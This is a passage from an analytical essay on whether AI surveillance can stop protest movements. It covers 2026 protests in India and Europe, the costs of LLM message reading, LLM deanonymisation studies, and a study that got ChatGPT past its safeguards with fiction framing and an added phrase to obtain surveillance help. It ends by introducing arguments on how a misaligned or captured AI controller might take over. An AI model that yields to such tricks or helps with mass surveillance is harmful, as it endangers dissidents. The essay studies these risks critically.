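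These changes were larger in provinces with more developed police surveillance. But the disaster itself lowered people's opinion of the government, and censorship is not the same as surveillance. People might have lost confidence because they saw posts disappear, without thinking much about who was watching them.

A newer and much larger experiment measured behavior, though only whether people answered a question. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Security forces there had killed hundreds during mass protests in January 2022. Some participants first read that the government might be able to see their online activity, others read that encryption would keep their answers private, and the rest read neither message.

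Reminding participants of surveillance lowered the response rate to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. Promising them privacy had no detectable effect, which suggests that frightening people may be easier than reassuring them. The reminder lowered the response rate by 6.1 points among participants who regularly followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among the others.

An average effect of three points is small, and skipping a question is very different from staying away from a protest. The difference between the two groups may matter more, because the people who became most cautious were generally more willing to express political opinions. If organisers tend to come from the same group, surveillance could affect them more than the average suggests. But Karpa thinks these people were better at judging which topics were dangerous. That skill may also help people organise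 without attracting attention.

### Whether the fear lasts

Most of these experiments measure a reaction within minutes. Over months or years, people may find that surveillance is less dangerous than they feared. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying. Political protest is punished much more harshly than breaking everyday rules, so people may be slower to test that risk.

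Surveillance may even encourage dissent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a formal model in which people expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear. But surveillance also provides information about the value of the existing order. When citizens have access to public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate, and dissent may increase. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often that happens.

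*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that digital surveillance can silence people and identify opponents in the short run, but that AI probably cannot reliably predict and prevent dissent across a whole country. It describes China's government as alternating between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. It recommends that democracy activists challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything.

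Testing whether the surveillance software is as capable as people fear is risky for whoever goes first. If a hundred people attend a banned meeting and the police arrest none of them, others may conclude that the software is less capable than they thought. If the police arrest the three people who called the meeting, the arrests may restore the fear, even if the names came from an informant. Outsiders couldn't tell how the police got the names, and a government could encourage them to credit the software.

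## Reports of AI surveillance at recent protests

In the summer of 2026, students in Delhi protested for 36 days under surveillance by drones, police in smart glasses and a van with facial recognition cameras. Their movement kept growing, and the education minister resigned. Open AI surveillance did not stop this large movement, but India still had courts and opposition parties that could restrain the government.

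### How a joke became a movement

In May 2026, about 2.2 million young Indians took NEET, the entrance exam for medical schools, competing for some 130,000 places. The authorities voided the results because someone had probably leaked the paper. Around the same time, the chief justice compared jobless young people to cockroaches. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes how the exam scandal turned an online joke, the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), into an outlet for students' anger. The name mocks Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party.

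Officials probably noticed the movement early. On 21 May the social network X withheld the CJP's account, and the Delhi High Court later restored it, according to The News Minute's *Jantar Mantar to farmer protests*. X normally withholds accounts in response to legal demands. Officials did not need AI to spot the movement, because it was publicizing itself to millions of followers.

Newsday (2026) reported that the first protest at Jantar Mantar, a square in Delhi where the government allows demonstrations, drew only hundreds of people on 20 June. Hundreds then camped there for a month. IntelliNews judged in *Cockroach Party protests in India end with government accepting all demands* (2026) that the CJP had not shown that it could mobilise people on the ground until 20 July, when it called a march to parliament.

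That day the authorities cut off mobile internet, closed nearby metro stations and sent in riot police with batons, according to NPR's *India's Gen Z 'Cockroach People's Party' started as satire*. AFP's *India's 'Cockroach' movement vows to protest until education minister resigns* (2026) reported a crowd of thousands and at least 180 people injured, while New Lines Magazine reported a crowd of tens of thousands. Amnesty International's *India* verified that police in Delhi and a town in Bihar used pellet-firing shotguns, tear gas and electric shock devices over the next few days.

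Protests continued after the police stopped the march. ACLED, an organisation that records protests and political violence, counted more than 400 in the final week, across all 28 states. In ACLED's *How did the ‘Cockroach Janta Party’ take on Modi — and win?* (2026), the analyst Pearl Pandya says the movement escalated after the crackdown, which later protests also condemned. On 25 July the minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned. According to The Pioneer's *‘Cockroaches’ win big as Pradhan quits* (2026), the government also agreed to compensate the families of students who had died by suicide and to take no action against student protesters.

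### What the cameras in Delhi did

Sharma and Vengattil, who covered the protest for Reuters, described a police van called Ikshana with cameras on a tall mast. A screen inside showed a passing reporter's face in a green box, next to a score for "face accuracy". An officer said the computers highlighted people with a criminal history and helped count the crowd.

After the clashes of 20 July, the police put four more facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. Mehrotra's *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (2026) reports, citing police sources, that these units compared faces only with existing police records and did not use India's national identity database. However, The News Minute's *Explained* notes that official and press accounts put the number of records at anywhere from 20,000 to about 350,000. It also cites a 2019 investigation that found police had compiled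 a separate dataset of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" from protest footage. Even if footage from one protest leads to no stops that year, it could therefore help police recognise someone at the next protest.

The police and their opponents described several other kinds of surveillance.

| Method | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled street cameras | Identifying people in footage of the clashes | The News Minute |
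| A permanent tower at the site | Filming protesters continuously, even while they ate and rested, according to a court petition | The News Minute |
| Drones, hired photographers and body cameras | Watching and recording the crowd | Inzamam and Kar |
| Officers checking arrivals | Writing down protesters' Instagram names | Sharma and Vengattil |
| Officers at metro stations | Detaining students they recognised from footage, according to one student | Inzamam and Kar |

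The metro detentions come closest to prevention, since they could have kept people from reaching the square. But William Tharien, the student who described them, said that officers recognised people by things like their bags and masks. Officers could have done that with software or from memory. The account also doesn't show how many people the police detained or whether any were organisers.

The Instagram names could have helped with network analysis, because an account's followers and messages can show who knows whom. An inspector told Sharma and Vengattil that the checks were only meant to keep out people with criminal records. The two reporters did not report that the police mapped protesters' contacts.

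Police told India's Supreme Court that the facial recognition system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that a check of official records for 205 of them found that at least 25 were in prison on the dates when the system placed them at the protest.

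At least one in eight matches in this sample was therefore wrong. The check could only catch mistakes that involved prisoners, so the true error rate among the 205 may have been higher. But if the checkers deliberately looked for prisoners, the rate among all 2,873 could be lower.

Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes in a large crowd, as it would in a search of a whole country for organisers. A correct match shows only that someone with a police record came to the square. That person may be a man with an old conviction for theft who came to support his daughter. The person who planned the march may have no record.

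Civilsdaily reports that the Supreme Court quashed every police case arising from the student protests but allowed the government to proceed against the people the software had identified. Someone the software misidentified could therefore face more legal trouble than a protester whose case was quashed.

### What the surveillance failed to stop

The Week (2026) quoted the police calling facial recognition "a strong deterrent". The protests grew while it was in use, but the crowds might have been larger without it. In Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* (2026), a woman preparing for the civil service exam said she feared that police recordings could ruin her chances of a job. She came anyway, in a mask, without telling her family. Others with the same fear may have stayed at home, and reporters covering the protests would have missed them.

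The police violence of 20 July seems to have encouraged protest more than any fear of the cameras discouraged it. The sequence fits the kind of backlash that Siegel simulated. The internet shutdown and the blocked roads belong to an older kind of policing that doesn't require information about individuals. They kept the marchers away from parliament for a day but gave people in other cities a reason to protest.

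The government made little visible use of what it already knew about the movement's leaders. IntelliNews lists four coordinators, all publicly known: the founder, Abhijeet Dipke, and three spokespersons. The police didn't need network analysis to find them. Three of the four spoke in public on the day the campaign ended, two of them beside government ministers, so evidently those three were not in prison. The case therefore doesn't show whether the movement would have survived the arrest of its leaders. Arresting them might have changed little by late July, when there were protests in every state, but much more in May or early June, when the CJP was still mostly a social media page.

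Politics explains the government's retreat better than any failure of its software. Sen (2026), in *The Cockroach Protests*, argues that the movement was hard to contain because it cut across regions and the usual political divisions. Opposition parties had also taken up the cause, and the government feared losing a session of parliament in which it wanted to pass several important bills. A captured government that had already silenced parliament would not have had to worry about losing the session.

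The government also gave up little by conceding. Chatham House's *Has the ‘Cockroach’ movement changed Indian politics?* (2026) argued that the movement did not threaten the kind of revolution that India's neighbours had undergone. Losing a minister is much easier for a ruler to accept than losing power, so a ruler whose own position was at stake might have used the same surveillance far more harshly.

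Police reportedly filed complaints against some protesters after the protests ended. Rhiya Ahir, a model whose photograph in front of a police van became famous, told NPR (2026) that on the day she reported online abuse, police filed a complaint against her for joining the protests. According to local media, they also filed one against a 15-year-old girl whose video swearing about Modi had gone viral. Both were easy to identify because they had become well known, so the complaints are not evidence of what AI can do, but they do show that a government can concede to a movement and still frighten individual members later.

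### Public plans and private phones in Europe

France had an even larger movement that autumn. Students began protesting on 21 September over teacher shortages, run-down schools and the algorithm that allocates university places. On 17 October the yellow vests, an anti-government movement that began in 2018, joined them. The interior ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches that day, according to Mushro (2026), in *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*.

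In an opinion piece, Mushro writes that the French state put spyware on organisers' phones, had apps taken down and used software that scans camera images for violent events. Spyware would be the most useful of these for finding organisers, since it can expose their contacts and messages. The protesters also had a public online map on which anyone could mark roundabouts, toll booths and refineries. The police could read it too, but knowing the plan didn't help them much when there were so many places to defend, and the 110 marches went ahead.

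In Catalonia in 2019, a group called Tsunami Democràtic tried to keep its network of members hidden. Its app worked only after a newcomer scanned a code from an existing member. The app sorted people into small local cells and released the location of each action shortly beforehand, so an informer in one cell would have learned little about the others. The movement shut down an airport within hours of a court ruling that jailed Catalan leaders, and blocked a motorway for 30 hours.

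The Spanish state responded by acting against the app and people around the wider independence movement. The software site GitHub removed the download at the police's request. Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, later found that someone had used spyware to target at least 65 people connected to the movement. A terrorism investigation into Tsunami lasted almost five years before a procedural ruling ended it. Nothing in Mushro's account suggests that the spyware prevented the airport blockade, but years of investigation can wear down a movement even without convictions.

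In Manchester, police obtained one activist's messages from another person's phone. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) reports that in 2025 officers raided the home of a woman it calls Lena and seized her devices. Six months later they told her she would face no charges. Police later arrested a man the report calls Nara over a nonviolent 2024 protest, and the prosecution's evidence included a full transcript of Signal messages from Lena's phone.

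Signal encrypts messages as they travel, but both people in a conversation can read them on their own phones. The police used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to extract Lena's messages, including ones she had set to disappear. Someone who is careful with their own phone can therefore still be exposed by a friend's. If police repeated this from phone to phone, they would have a map of the group and a record of what its members said, which is much more informative than a list of calls.

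However, the Manchester case is evidence of surveillance after a protest. Nara was already a suspect by the time the transcript appeared in his case file, and Statewatch doesn't establish that Lena's messages led the police to him. The messages may only have strengthened a case officers had started from other evidence. Prosecution can still disable a small group, especially if its members stop trusting one another's phones.

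Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (October 2026) has separate chapters on phone extraction, spyware, facial recognition and social media monitoring. Its cases come from countries as different as Britain, Brazil and Egypt. Because it collects examples of abuse, it is a better guide to the range of methods in use than to how often any of them stops a protest.

### Searching for cars and reading posts in the United States

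American police can track protesters by their cars. Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that record the number plates of passing vehicles, and police forces can search one another's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed ten months of these searches. Ban the Cams' *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) reports that the analysis found hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 federal, state and local agencies, which often gave no reason beyond a word such as "protest". The searches covered both the nationwide "No Kings" rallies and individual groups, such as the animal rights organisation Direct Action Everywhere.

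A number plate record can place a car near a march, but it doesn't show who was driving or whether the driver organised anything. Repeated records of the same cars at small meetings would be more revealing. The summary gives no count of arrests and no example of a protest that the searches prevented, so the analysis is evidence that police collect this information, but not that collecting it weakens movements.

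Police in Philadelphia tried something closer to early detection. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a bulletin from a fusion centre, an office where police forces share intelligence. Its staff had searched the internet for posts by opponents of AI data centres, and warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking the facilities. Their evidence included a Facebook meme and references to a fictional war on machines in the novel *Dune*.

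The bulletin reported no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area, but it named three planned sites as possible targets of future protests and treated disruptive but lawful political activity as a warning sign. Philadelphia's police had mainly found angry people, and most angry people never organise anything. Chengdu's officials, by contrast, knew the date and place of a protest when they moved the weekend to prevent it.

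### Metro cameras in Moscow

Russia offers an older example of police using facial recognition against individuals. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and detained him in the metro a week later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities' use of facial recognition against him had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

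Police detained Glukhin after his protest. Reuters reported in 2023 that they were also using the metro cameras to detain people before protests. This is closer to pre-emptive targeting than anything reported from Delhi, but the cameras still need a list of faces to look for. They can find a known activist among millions of passengers, much as China's Golden Shield could find a blacklisted petitioner at a ticket office. Police can't use them to work out whom to add to the list. For that, they need earlier arrests, informants, online posts or some form of network analysis.

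This limits what can be done with face matching against a new movement whose organisers have no record of dissent, but face matching may do more damage to a movement that relies on the same experienced people every time.

### A government that fell in two days

A government can also misjudge the public even when discontent is visible. Inzamam and Kar note that protests by young people brought down governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal between 2022 and 2025. In Nepal, the government blocked 26 social media platforms in early September 2025, when young people were already posting angrily about the wealth of politicians' children. On 8 September police killed at least 19 people at protests in the capital and elsewhere. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day.

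If ministers had foreseen that reaction, they probably would not have imposed the ban, or would at least have withdrawn it sooner. They could easily have known that people were angry, but they seem to have missed how many would act on that anger and how quickly, which Kuran thought rulers would find hardest to see. Nepal's uprising shows how little time a government may have to correct a mistake once the police start shooting, but it doesn't test whether a state with advanced AI surveillance could have prevented the uprising.

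### Working with informants in the room

Activists in New York have lived with surveillance for decades and kept protesting. For *Undeterred*, Thomas-Hébert (2026) interviewed 40 activists and lawyers and spent 24 months between 2016 and 2019 among groups that practised civil disobedience. The main group, which Thomas-Hébert calls Collective Action Now, had organised hundreds of protests without permits despite confirmed police infiltration.

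Its members assumed that the police were listening. At the start of meetings, they asked any officers present to identify themselves, a custom that ACT UP, an AIDS activist group, had followed since the 1980s. Nobody expected an officer to come forward, and the audience booed and joked. An ACT UP member recalled that the group once discovered an infiltrator and decided not to tell him, because a known informant was easier to plan around than an unknown one.

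Thomas-Hébert argues that open and explicit nonviolence protected these groups. If everyone knows that the group rejects violence, a police agent who proposes it will stand out. Open meetings are also easier to join, and they leave an informant with fewer secrets to report. One veteran activist asked, "If they know everything we're doing, what do they know?" But a former ACT UP member said that small teams planned their riskier actions in secret, and that to his knowledge those plans never leaked.

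The study also includes unusually good evidence of how police get their information, from 600 to 700 New York police emails about Black Lives Matter marches in late 2014 and early 2015. A lawyer obtained the emails through a freedom of information request. Officers had searched social media for the marchers' routes but could not find them, because some groups had kept their routes private and others had not chosen one. So the police relied on undercover officers and informants who walked with the crowd. In one email, the sender asked whether an informant should stay at Grand Central station or follow the marchers.

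Software that reads every public post would have had the same difficulty, because the posts didn't contain the information. Live location data from phones might have helped, though mostly by showing where the crowd already was.

Thomas-Hébert acknowledges that the study could only include people who had stayed active, so it missed anyone whom surveillance had frightened away. The activists who remained also faced fairly mild consequences. In New York, a person who blocks a road expects to be released soon and can ask a lawyer to challenge the police. Guatemala's police tortured and killed people for taking part in secret organising, and announcing an action in advance there would have been extremely dangerous. The New York groups show that people can get used to being watched when it rarely leads to severe punishment.

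### Who describes the technology, and why

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from people with a reason to make them look powerful. Police who want to frighten troublemakers benefit from calling facial recognition a strong deterrent, and campaigners who want a court to ban it have reason to stress how much it can detect. Inzamam and Kar's article appeared under a line saying that India was using surveillance and AI "to stamp out dissent", although the protesters had won almost three months earlier. Even if such warnings are justified, they may spread some of the fear that the police want to create.

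Police also have reason to play down the technology, particularly in court. In July, the activist Aishe Ghosh asked the Delhi High Court to declare the mass surveillance of protesters unconstitutional. The government's lawyer replied that police routinely recorded protests at Jantar Mantar and that this was not surveillance. CP Plus, which supplied the van's equipment, had advertised its "Advanced AI-powered" cameras in a 2023 post. Sharma and Vengattil reported that the company removed the post during the controversy and said the police were responsible for how they used the system.

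The choice of cases introduces a larger bias, because the protests in this section are mostly ones that took place despite surveillance. Reporters went to Delhi because there was a huge protest to cover. If police in another Indian city had identified six students planning a sit-in and warned their parents, reporters would have had nothing to photograph, and the students might have kept quiet about it. People can describe arrests at metro stations afterwards, but a student who reads about the cameras and decides to stay home leaves no trace.

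Documents that police wrote for their own use, or had to produce for a court, are more reliable than either side's public statements. The New York emails and the Manchester transcript are both of this kind. They show that officers relied on informants in one case and on a seized phone in the other. The police did not need software in either case to work out who was central to a network.

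## What language models add to surveillance

A transcript like the one from Lena's phone is far more useful to the police than a list of calls, but somebody has to read it. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they contact, from spying, which listens to what they say. Phones, payment cards and cheap storage made mass surveillance possible. Mass spying remained impractical because people had to sort through the conversations, but Schneier expects AI to remove that limit.

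Spying with human agents takes a great many people. The Stasi had roughly 180,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or one for every 89 citizens. Governments can save labour by having computers search for keywords, but people can easily choose other words. Most posts that contain a keyword are also useless to the police, as Qin and colleagues found with strike keywords on Weibo.

A language model can sort posts by what they mean. It could also supply information that centrality scores lack. Chloe's messages, for example, would probably show whether she was planning a strike or running a bakery. Schneier suggests that software could uncover an organisation's structure by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then finding those who pass the instructions on. Such software could also search old messages, so the police could find out after a strike who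 first proposed it. Schneier's essay doesn't test any of these systems.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

If an adult sends and receives a total of 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words each, that is about 550,000 words a year, or 730,000 tokens, the word fragments on which AI companies base their prices. A clerk reading 250 words a minute would need about 36 hours to read them. To read the messages of 10 million adults, a government would need more than 180,000 full-time clerks, about as many people as the Stasi had informants.

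A language model could do the same reading for between four cents and about two dollars per person.

| Model and date of price | Price per million tokens read | One person's messages for a year | Messages of 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, November 2026 | about $0.05 | $0.04 | $0.4 million |
| DeepSeek V3, early 2026 | $0.28 | $0.20 | $2 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4, early 2026 | $3.00 | $2.19 | $22 million |

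The first price comes from *SCARVA* (2026), a study of software security in which GPT-5.6 Luna typically used 1.8 million tokens per assessment, which cost nine cents. This price is only a rough guide, because the model probably reread much of the same text, and companies often charge less for repeated text. The other two prices come from *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). Having the model write summaries would raise each price slightly.

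Cheaper models can perform nearly as well as expensive ones. In the study of security incidents, DeepSeek V3 had a recall of 89% at a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4, which had a recall of 94%. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites an early comparison in which ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than online workers, for about a thirtieth of the price. Friends planning a strike may write in private jokes and half-finished sentences, which could be harder to interpret than the material in these tests.

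The prices also leave out the cost of obtaining the messages. Police in Manchester had to seize a phone to read Lena's, and a government that wanted everyone's would need spyware or the cooperation of the companies that carry them. It might not need an AI company's cooperation, because it could run a model on its own computers, as the SCARVA researchers did with Google's Gemma 4. It could then ignore restrictions like the ban on mass domestic surveillance that Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon.

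### Finding the person behind an account

Many activists post under pseudonyms. Working out who is behind a pseudonymous account or record, known as deanonymisation, used to require either structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do it from ordinary posts.

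In their method, a language model first extracts clues from a person's posts, such as their job, city and interests. Software then searches a large collection of profiles for similar ones. Finally, a model compares the closest candidates and picks the best match, or none. The researchers also had models rate or rank the matches, so that they could choose how certain a match had to be to count.

To check the results, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They found people who had linked their accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tested whether the method could match the halves. For comparison, they adapted an older method that had identified people from their Netflix film ratings.

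The table gives recall at 99% precision, which is the share of people the method correctly matched when only one match in 100 was wrong.

| Test | Number of candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Matching Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |
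| Matching Reddit users' film discussions in different communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

Most of the improvement in the first test came from the final stage, in which a model compared the candidates. Without that stage, searching for similar profiles achieved a recall of only 4.4%.

Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent web access and descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. It named 11, and the team judged nine of those correct but could not fully verify them.

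### Larger pools and rarer matches

Finding someone gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but the decline was gradual. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the method had a recall of 68.3% at 90% precision. With 89,000, recall was still 55.2%. Lermen and colleagues fitted the line

*recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)*,

so each tenfold increase in candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. For a country of 10 million adults, the formula predicts a recall of 36%. This extends the line to a pool more than 100 times as large as any they tested, so the real figure could be quite different. Results at the strictest setting also varied. In the test of pool size, recall at 99% precision with all 89,000 accounts was 33%, rather than the 45% in the main test.

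These tests assumed that every person had a match among the candidates. The researchers also estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. That estimate is very uncertain, because such precision requires the method to wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who have no match, and the researchers tested it on just 5,000 such people. Even if it made no mistakes with those 5,000, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, and then only one or two of every 100 matches it reported would be right.

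A government with a database of all its citizens would have fewer missing matches, since everyone posting from inside the country should be in it. But exiles and foreign supporters also post about protests, and the method might match some of them to the wrong people at home.

### Cautious dissidents

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile probably share more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous, so tests on them may overstate recall. The Reddit tests partly avoid this problem but introduce another, because two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles their secret one.

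The film discussions are the best evidence of how much caution might help. At 90% precision, the method matched only 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, compared with 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. An activist who never writes about work, family or hobbies should therefore be much harder to identify than a typical forum user. But an organiser has to persuade strangers to trust them, often over months, and may reveal a few personal details in the process.

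Lermen and colleagues argue that wrong guesses should be no more common for real anonymous accounts than in their tests. Even if that is true, precision could fall. Suppose the method names 540 of 1,000 ordinary users correctly and 60 wrongly, a precision of 90%. If it correctly names a tenth as many cautious users but makes the same number of mistakes, it will be right 54 times and wrong 60 times, a precision of 47%. A government could insist on greater certainty, but it would then identify even fewer cautious users.

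Police can often identify an anonymous user more easily without a language model. They can order a domestic social network to hand over a phone number, so deanonymisation by language model would be most useful for accounts on foreign platforms that refuse such orders. Deanonymisation also provides only a name, so police would still have to interpret what the person wrote to find out whether they organise anything.

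### Which requests ChatGPT answered

Building a surveillance system takes technical skill, which language models can also supply. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested 110 requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and half used known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. Hussain counted answers that gave substantial help with the surveillance task.

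| Kind of request | Number of requests | Number answered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning physical surveillance, such as camera networks | 15 | 12 |
| Profiling, locating or identifying individuals | 17 | 12 |
| Writing code for surveillance tools | 17 | 11 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or political beliefs | 16 | 11 |
| Designing automated systems that monitor people and raise alerts | 15 | 8 |
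| Combining several of these | 12 | 11 |

ChatGPT answered 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks. When Hussain added a standard phrase to the start of the 22 plain requests that had failed and tried them again, ChatGPT answered eight of them.

The model most often refused to help with disinformation and censorship. It answered only two of the seven plain requests for automated monitoring systems, but all four plain requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain thinks it failed to recognise that capabilities that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together, although four requests are too few to establish a pattern. In some replies, the model refused but then gave useful material, which in three cases included code for a narrower version of what Hussain had asked for.

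The percentages apply only to this set of requests, which Hussain refined by trial and error. One person judged all the answers, and the website did not show which version of the model was responding. Hussain did not compare the answers with what a person could find through an ordinary web search, and acknowledges that much of the material is probably available elsewhere. The main benefit may be that ChatGPT gathers it in one place and adapts it to the user's needs, which would help a small police force with few engineers more than a large intelligence agency.

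Hussain measured whether ChatGPT would help design surveillance, which is a different question from whether the resulting system would find the right people.

### What banned users asked for

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned give some idea of what officials want from language models. One report, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), describes users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for a tool to monitor foreign social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and reported them to the Chinese authorities, including intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not confirm these claims. The users had ChatGPT correct the tool's code, but the code mostly specified a small Meta model, Llama 3.1, for the analysis.

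OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. China's Golden Shield already sent similar alerts about ticket purchases. Another user asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. This exchange is not evidence of what a model could do with the organisers' private messages.

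The requests continued in 2026. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), published in June, describes accounts that asked for assessments of the risks from protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also requested a design for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on how to collect it.

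The largest operation in these reports still used a lot of human labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The campaign involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models that the operators ran themselves. The user's reports described more than 100 tactics, including mass complaints to get dissidents' accounts restricted and a fake obituary for an activist who was still alive. Much of this resembles the Stasi's programme of decomposition.

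Language models may have made each member of that staff more productive, but OpenAI's evidence can't show by how much. Some of the work, such as the fake obituary that appeared in 2023, also predates today's models.

ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a smear campaign against a Japanese politician, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI can report only on users of its own models, and only those it catches. Officials with a good in-house system would have little reason to use ChatGPT, so these cases probably show less sophisticated government use. OpenAI also has an interest in how it presents them, because its October 2025 report contrasts authoritarian AI with the "democratic AI" the company says it is building.

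### A second check on the list

A language model could make a search of a whole country more precise. In the earlier example, software that searched 10 million adults for 1,000 organisers flagged 900 of them and about 10,000 other people, a precision of 8%. Suppose a language model then reads the messages of everyone on that list, keeps 90% of the organisers and rejects 95% of the others. That leaves 810 organisers and 500 other people, and the precision is

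*810 ÷ (810 + 500) ≈ 62%*.

Reading a year of messages from all 10,900 people would cost about $24,000 at Claude Sonnet 4's price, so a government could afford a much more expensive model for this step. A third check with the same error rates would raise precision to about 97%, but the list would then include only 729 of the 1,000 organisers.

These error rates are invented, and the calculation works only if the checks err independently. That means the second check must be no more likely to wrongly flag people the first check wrongly flagged than to wrongly flag anyone else. In practice, it probably would be more likely to. The software might flag a union clerk because she phones hundreds of members, and the language model might flag her too, because her messages are probably full of meetings and complaints about employers.

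If the second check rejects fewer of the people wrongly flagged by the first, precision falls quickly.

| Share of non-organisers the second check rejects | Non-organisers left on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 62% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 29% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 14% |

Using models from two different companies may not solve this problem. Hussain also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 judge ChatGPT's answers. When the models disagreed with the human reviewer, both tended to count an answer as helpful when the human thought it contained too little detail. If the human was right, both models made the same kind of mistake.

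Still, checking the same data a second time can help a great deal. In the test by Lermen and colleagues, having a model compare the closest candidates raised recall at 99% precision about tenfold, even though it used the same profiles as the search. A check that used different data, such as records of who attended a meeting, would be more likely to catch mistakes that both models make.

Extra checks on the people already flagged can't find the 100 organisers the first check missed. If those organisers plan face to face, reading everyone's messages might not find them either.

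### Telling organisers from talkers

None of these studies tested whether a language model can identify a movement's organisers before it acts, and distinguish them from people who only talk about protest. Suppose two nurses each write to a friend, "We should all walk out." One is tired after a long shift and will forget the idea by morning. The other has already spoken to colleagues on every ward, but has put none of that in writing. A model given only the two messages cannot identify the organiser, though it might if it also had a record of a meeting hall booking or a sudden increase in messages to other wards.

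A fair test would need private messages from before a movement became public, and separate evidence of who organised it. It would also need to include groups that talked about protest but never acted. Otherwise, a model could score well by treating all angry talk as organising. Researchers would also have to disguise the events, as in SocietyBench, so that the model could not rely on training data about what happened.

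Outside researchers rarely have such messages, while police with seized phones and old case files may have thousands. A government could therefore run the test in secret, and the public wouldn't know the results. But the results might not hold for the next movement, because people who expect software to read their messages will write less or use coded language.

Some future organisers also can't be identified in advance because they haven't yet decided to organise anything. A nurse who is only complaining in March may start planning a strike in April, after the police kill a colleague. Software that reads messages continuously could detect the change, but the police might then have only a few days to respond.

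A ruler who can't tell people who organise protests from people who only talk about them could instead send a warning to everyone on the list. A language model could cheaply write 10,900 personal warnings, each quoting something the recipient had said in private. That would frighten many people without any arrests. It would also reveal to thousands of people who had never planned a protest that the government was reading their messages, and some might become angry enough to join one.

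## Whether a captured or misaligned controller could escape popular resistance

A ruler who provokes mass protests still depends on police who may refuse to shoot and workers who may strike. AI could replace both. Some researchers think a controller with AI surveillance, AI-controlled weapons and AI workers would no longer need to fear its population.

### The argument in steps

Two works from 2025 supply most of this argument. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could seize a state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask how people could lose their influence without anyone planning it, as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Neither work sets out the argument in exactly this form, but together they support these premises:

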